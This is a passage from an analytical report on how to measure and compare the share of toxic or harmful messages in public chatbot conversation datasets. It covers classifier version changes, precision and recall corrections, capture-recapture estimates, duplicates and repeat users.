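
The fairest comparison is between Detoxify and Llama Guard, because they scored the same number of turns, presumably the same ones. Llama Guard flagged 2.8 times as many turns as Detoxify (own calculation), even though its threshold looks much stricter (0.9 versus 0.5). The two programs' scores aren't on a common scale, so their thresholds can't be compared directly.

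OpenAI's rate is provisional because the maintainer is still scoring the file. The scoring follows the file's order, so the finished part overrepresents the chatbot services that appear early. The overall rate would match the Claude models' 2.98% if 3.2% of the remaining turns were flagged, and Llama Guard's 4.80% if 7.5% were (own calculations). A rate of 3.2% in the remaining turns is quite possible, so the order of the two middle rows is unreliable.

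Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's tool could easily both flag about 3% of turns and still disagree on most of the turns they flagged, because their categories differ. Misinformation was by far the most common label when Claude judged whole *sharetrawl* conversations, and OpenAI's tool has no such category.

### Different versions of one tool

Pozzobon and colleagues measured how much a tool's scores can change while its name stays the same. They took a web-text dataset that had been scored with Perspective before September 2020 and rescored the same text in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts, meaning sentence openings that scored above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (own calculation; the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

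Old scores also distorted comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, reported Perspective scores for 37 language models. When the saved outputs were rescored, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and the ranks of 24 models changed, although the benchmark had been running for only about six months. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective explaining the differences. They recommend that researchers publish the date of scoring and rescore old text before comparing it with new text.

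OpenAI's moderation tool went through several versions during the period these datasets cover. Zheng and colleagues tested version 006, released on 25 August 2023, but their test can't show whether upgrading would raise or lower the flagged share of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test included no toxic messages that version 005 had flagged, and version 006 may miss some of those.

The largest change to OpenAI's Moderation API came in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, one of them for violent wrongdoing. It also outperformed its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. Either change could raise the flagged share of a dataset even if its users had not changed. The older model had limited support for languages other than English, which account for almost half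 of WildChat's turns.

OpenAI also adjusted the scores to better represent the probability of a violation, so a cutoff like 0.01 may select different messages before and after the change. Kireyev's data rely on the scores that came with each dataset. The risky share ranges from 5.7% to 34.2% across the LMSYS models, well below WildChat's 39% to 82%. But the LMSYS scores date from 2023, and the WildChat conversations in this comparison began in August 2024. If OpenAI's newer scoring model was used for the WildChat conversations, part of the gap comes from the change in scoring.

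Rescoring everything with a single version would remove the problem, but it would have to be the new version. OpenAI lists text-moderation-007, which the 2024 model replaced, as deprecated, so researchers can't count on reproducing older results.

### Correcting a flagged share for errors

The share of messages that a tool flags correctly equals both the flagged share times precision and the prevalence times recall. Setting the two equal turns a flagged share into an estimate of prevalence:

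prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ recall.

ToxicChat shows how large the correction can be, because Lin and colleagues tested several classifiers against human labels. The last column shows the result of applying the formula in reverse to the 7.1% of messages that people labeled toxic (own calculation).

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Share of messages it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
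| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 6.4% |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% | 87% |

The same messages would look almost entirely harmless or almost entirely toxic, depending on the classifier. Only the model trained on ToxicChat's messages comes close to the rate found by human labelers. OpenAI's tool would flag 1.0%, about one-seventh of the human labelers' rate.

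The shares are approximate. Lin and colleagues say the test covered only human-labeled messages, but HateBERT's figures are impossible for that group. They count 5,634 human-labeled messages in the whole dataset, so the test half should contain about 2,800, and HateBERT would have had to flag more than 4,400 to get its figures (own calculation). The figures are consistent with a test on all 5,083 messages in the test half.

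### Why the factor of seven doesn't apply to LMSYS-Chat-1M

The same correction does not seem to carry over to LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though that dataset comes from the same website as ToxicChat. OpenAI's tool flagged 4.03% of its English opening messages, and multiplying by 7.2 would make 29% of them toxic (own calculation), four times the rate that people found in ToxicChat. For WildChat's user turns, the same step would raise the rate from 6.05% to 44%.

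The most likely cause is the Vicuna demo's input filter, which used the same tool. If 100 toxic messages reached the log, the tool caught 12 of them, and the filter had already blocked another 50, the tool's recall would be 62 of the 150 toxic messages people typed, or 41%. The correction factor would be about two (own calculation, assuming unchanged precision). The tool would flag about 1% of ToxicChat but flagged 4% of the LMSYS openings, which suggests that the filter, the tool's version or the users changed after the first two weeks.

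Recall also depends on the kind of content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the current model's accuracy by category, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. The model scores 0.950 on sexual content, 0.747 on advice about illicit acts and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Older versions had different scores, but if they were also strongest on sexual content, they would miss less in a dataset full of explicit stories than in one full of polite requests for help with fraud, so a factor measured on one mix of content would be wrong for the other.

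Precision also changes with the share of toxic messages, even if the tool treats each message the same way. The ToxicChat figures imply about 42 correct flags and 8 false alarms. If there were a tenth as many toxic messages and the same number of harmless ones, the tool would make about 4 correct flags and still about 8 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 84% to about a third, and the right correction factor would be about three (own calculation).

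The factor is uncertain even for ToxicChat. The test included only about 360 toxic messages, so sampling error alone could put recall anywhere from about 9% to 15%, and the factor anywhere from 5.5 to 9.6 (own calculation).

Correcting the percentage for LMSYS-Chat-1M would require labels from that dataset. People could read random samples of flagged and unflagged messages, weight the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group, and add the results. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of the flagged openings and 3% of the unflagged ones were harmful, the prevalence would be 4.03% × 0.80 + 95.97% × 0.03, or 6.1%. Most of the work would go into the unflagged sample, because a small error there applies to almost the whole dataset.

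### Estimating what both tools missed

The overlap between two tools gives another estimate that needs no human labels. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. Detoxify therefore caught 3.73 ÷ 6.05, or 62%, of the turns that OpenAI's tool caught. If it also caught 62% of all toxic turns, the total is 8.12% ÷ 0.62, or about 13.2%. In general,

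estimated total = (share flagged by A × share flagged by B) ÷ share flagged by both.

At least one tool flagged 10.46% of user turns, so the estimate implies that both tools missed another 2.7%. The same method gives 8.1% for chatbot turns, compared with the 6.58% that at least one tool flagged (own calculations).

The method assumes that every flag is correct. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, but gave no percentage. If a fifth of these single-tool flags were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 13.2% to 10.8%. If half were, it would fall to 7.8%, below the share that the tools flagged (own calculations). False alarms shared by both tools hardly affect the result.

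It also assumes that the tools catch toxic turns independently, which is doubtful because their catches could overlap more or less than independence predicts. If 50 of 100 toxic turns are blatant and 50 are subtle, and two tools each catch 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, then each tool catches 50 turns and they share 34. The formula then gives 74 toxic turns instead of 100. Language could cause a similar underestimate in WildChat. Detoxify doesn't support Chinese, and OpenAI's older models were weaker outside English, so the two tools probably missed many of the same turns.

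If one tool catches 80% of the insults and 20% of the sex scenes, and the other does the reverse, the formula overestimates the total. With 50 turns of each kind, both tools flag only 16 of the 100 turns, so the formula gives 156. The same may happen with WildChat, since Detoxify reacts to swearing and OpenAI's tool can flag an explicit scene that contains none.

Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so the 13% could be too low or too high. It also leaves out anything that neither tool can recognize, such as a calmly worded request for help with fraud, which both tools would almost certainly have missed in 2023. The estimate is best read as a rough total for the kinds of text these two tools look for, not as a harmful-request rate.

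### Duplicates and scripts

Removing duplicates might raise the flagged share in LMSYS-Chat-1M. People often resend the same explicit prompt, but people or scripts may have repeated harmless messages even more often. Only 38% of the English opening messages are distinct, while 37% of flagged user turns are copies of earlier ones. If the 37% figure also holds for openings, removing all copies would raise the flagged share of openings from 4.0% to about 6.7% (own calculation).

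An automated script can raise or lower the flagged share, depending on what it sends. If 5% of a million conversations are flagged, adding 200,000 harmless conversations from a single script lowers the share to 4.2%, while adding 200,000 that are all flagged raises it to 20.8%. A few automated users can therefore raise the percentage much more easily than they can lower it, at least when the starting share is low.

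### Language and length filters

Kireyev and the ToxicChat team both kept only English messages, which makes labeling easier but changes the population being measured. Restricting WildChat's 2024 release to English lowers its share of flagged conversations from 19.4% to 16.5%. Even if classifier errors in other languages explain part of the difference, the English figure doesn't describe the site's users as a whole.

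Lin and colleagues also dropped messages of fewer than three words. If these made up 5% of the original messages and were all harmless greetings, keeping them would have lowered the toxicity rate from 7.1% to 6.7% (own calculation). Such a filter would affect a study of later turns more, because "go on" can be a request for the next part of an explicit story.

### Repeat users

Suppose 99 people each have one harmless conversation and one person has 25 flagged ones. Then about 20% of conversations are flagged, but only 1% of people have a flagged conversation. Both percentages are correct, but a headline about "users" should use the second.

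This concentration varies across Kireyev's WildChat samples. The GPT-4o sample of general traffic has 14,848 conversations from 9,260 IP addresses, or 1.6 per address. The GPT-4.1 mini sample has 12,061 conversations from 2,231 addresses, or 5.4 per address (own calculation). In that sample, 83% of conversations come from an address that appears more than once, so a fairly small group may have produced much of GPT-4.1 mini's 81.6% share of risky openings.

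Repeat users also make a large sample less informative than it looks. When Kireyev accounted for repeated addresses in a sample of 29,936 GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, the margin of error for the effect of a refusal became 6.55 times as large. For that estimate, the sample gave about as much information as 700 independent conversations (own calculation). The increase could be larger or smaller for the share of conversations flagged, but a margin of error that treats every conversation as coming from a different person will usually be too narrow.

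### Samples built for another purpose

Researchers sometimes deliberately build samples with a high share of harmful material because their analysis needs it. Creo and colleagues classed 5% of their pooled conversations as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks. For their analysis of complexity, they sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each class from each of six datasets. About half of the resulting 103,981 conversations are jailbreaks by their rule (own calculation, assuming the larger datasets supplied their full quota of normal conversations). This is a sensible way to compare classes, but a jailbreak rate calculated from the sample would be about ten times the rate in the pool.

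### What a reported percentage should state

Two percentages are comparable only if their reports give the following information, and the answers match or the reader can adjust for the differences:

- whether the percentage counts turns, exchanges, conversations or people
- whether it covers the user's text, the chatbot's text or both
- which tool or judge produced the labels, in which version, on what date and with which categories
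- the threshold and, if there were several tools, whether a flag from one was enough
- the tool's precision and recall on a sample of the same data, if the percentage is meant as an estimate of prevalence
- which release of the dataset the researchers used, and what they or its maintainers removed, including other languages, short messages, duplicates and flagged conversations
- how many users or addresses are in the sample, and how much of it comes from the most active ones
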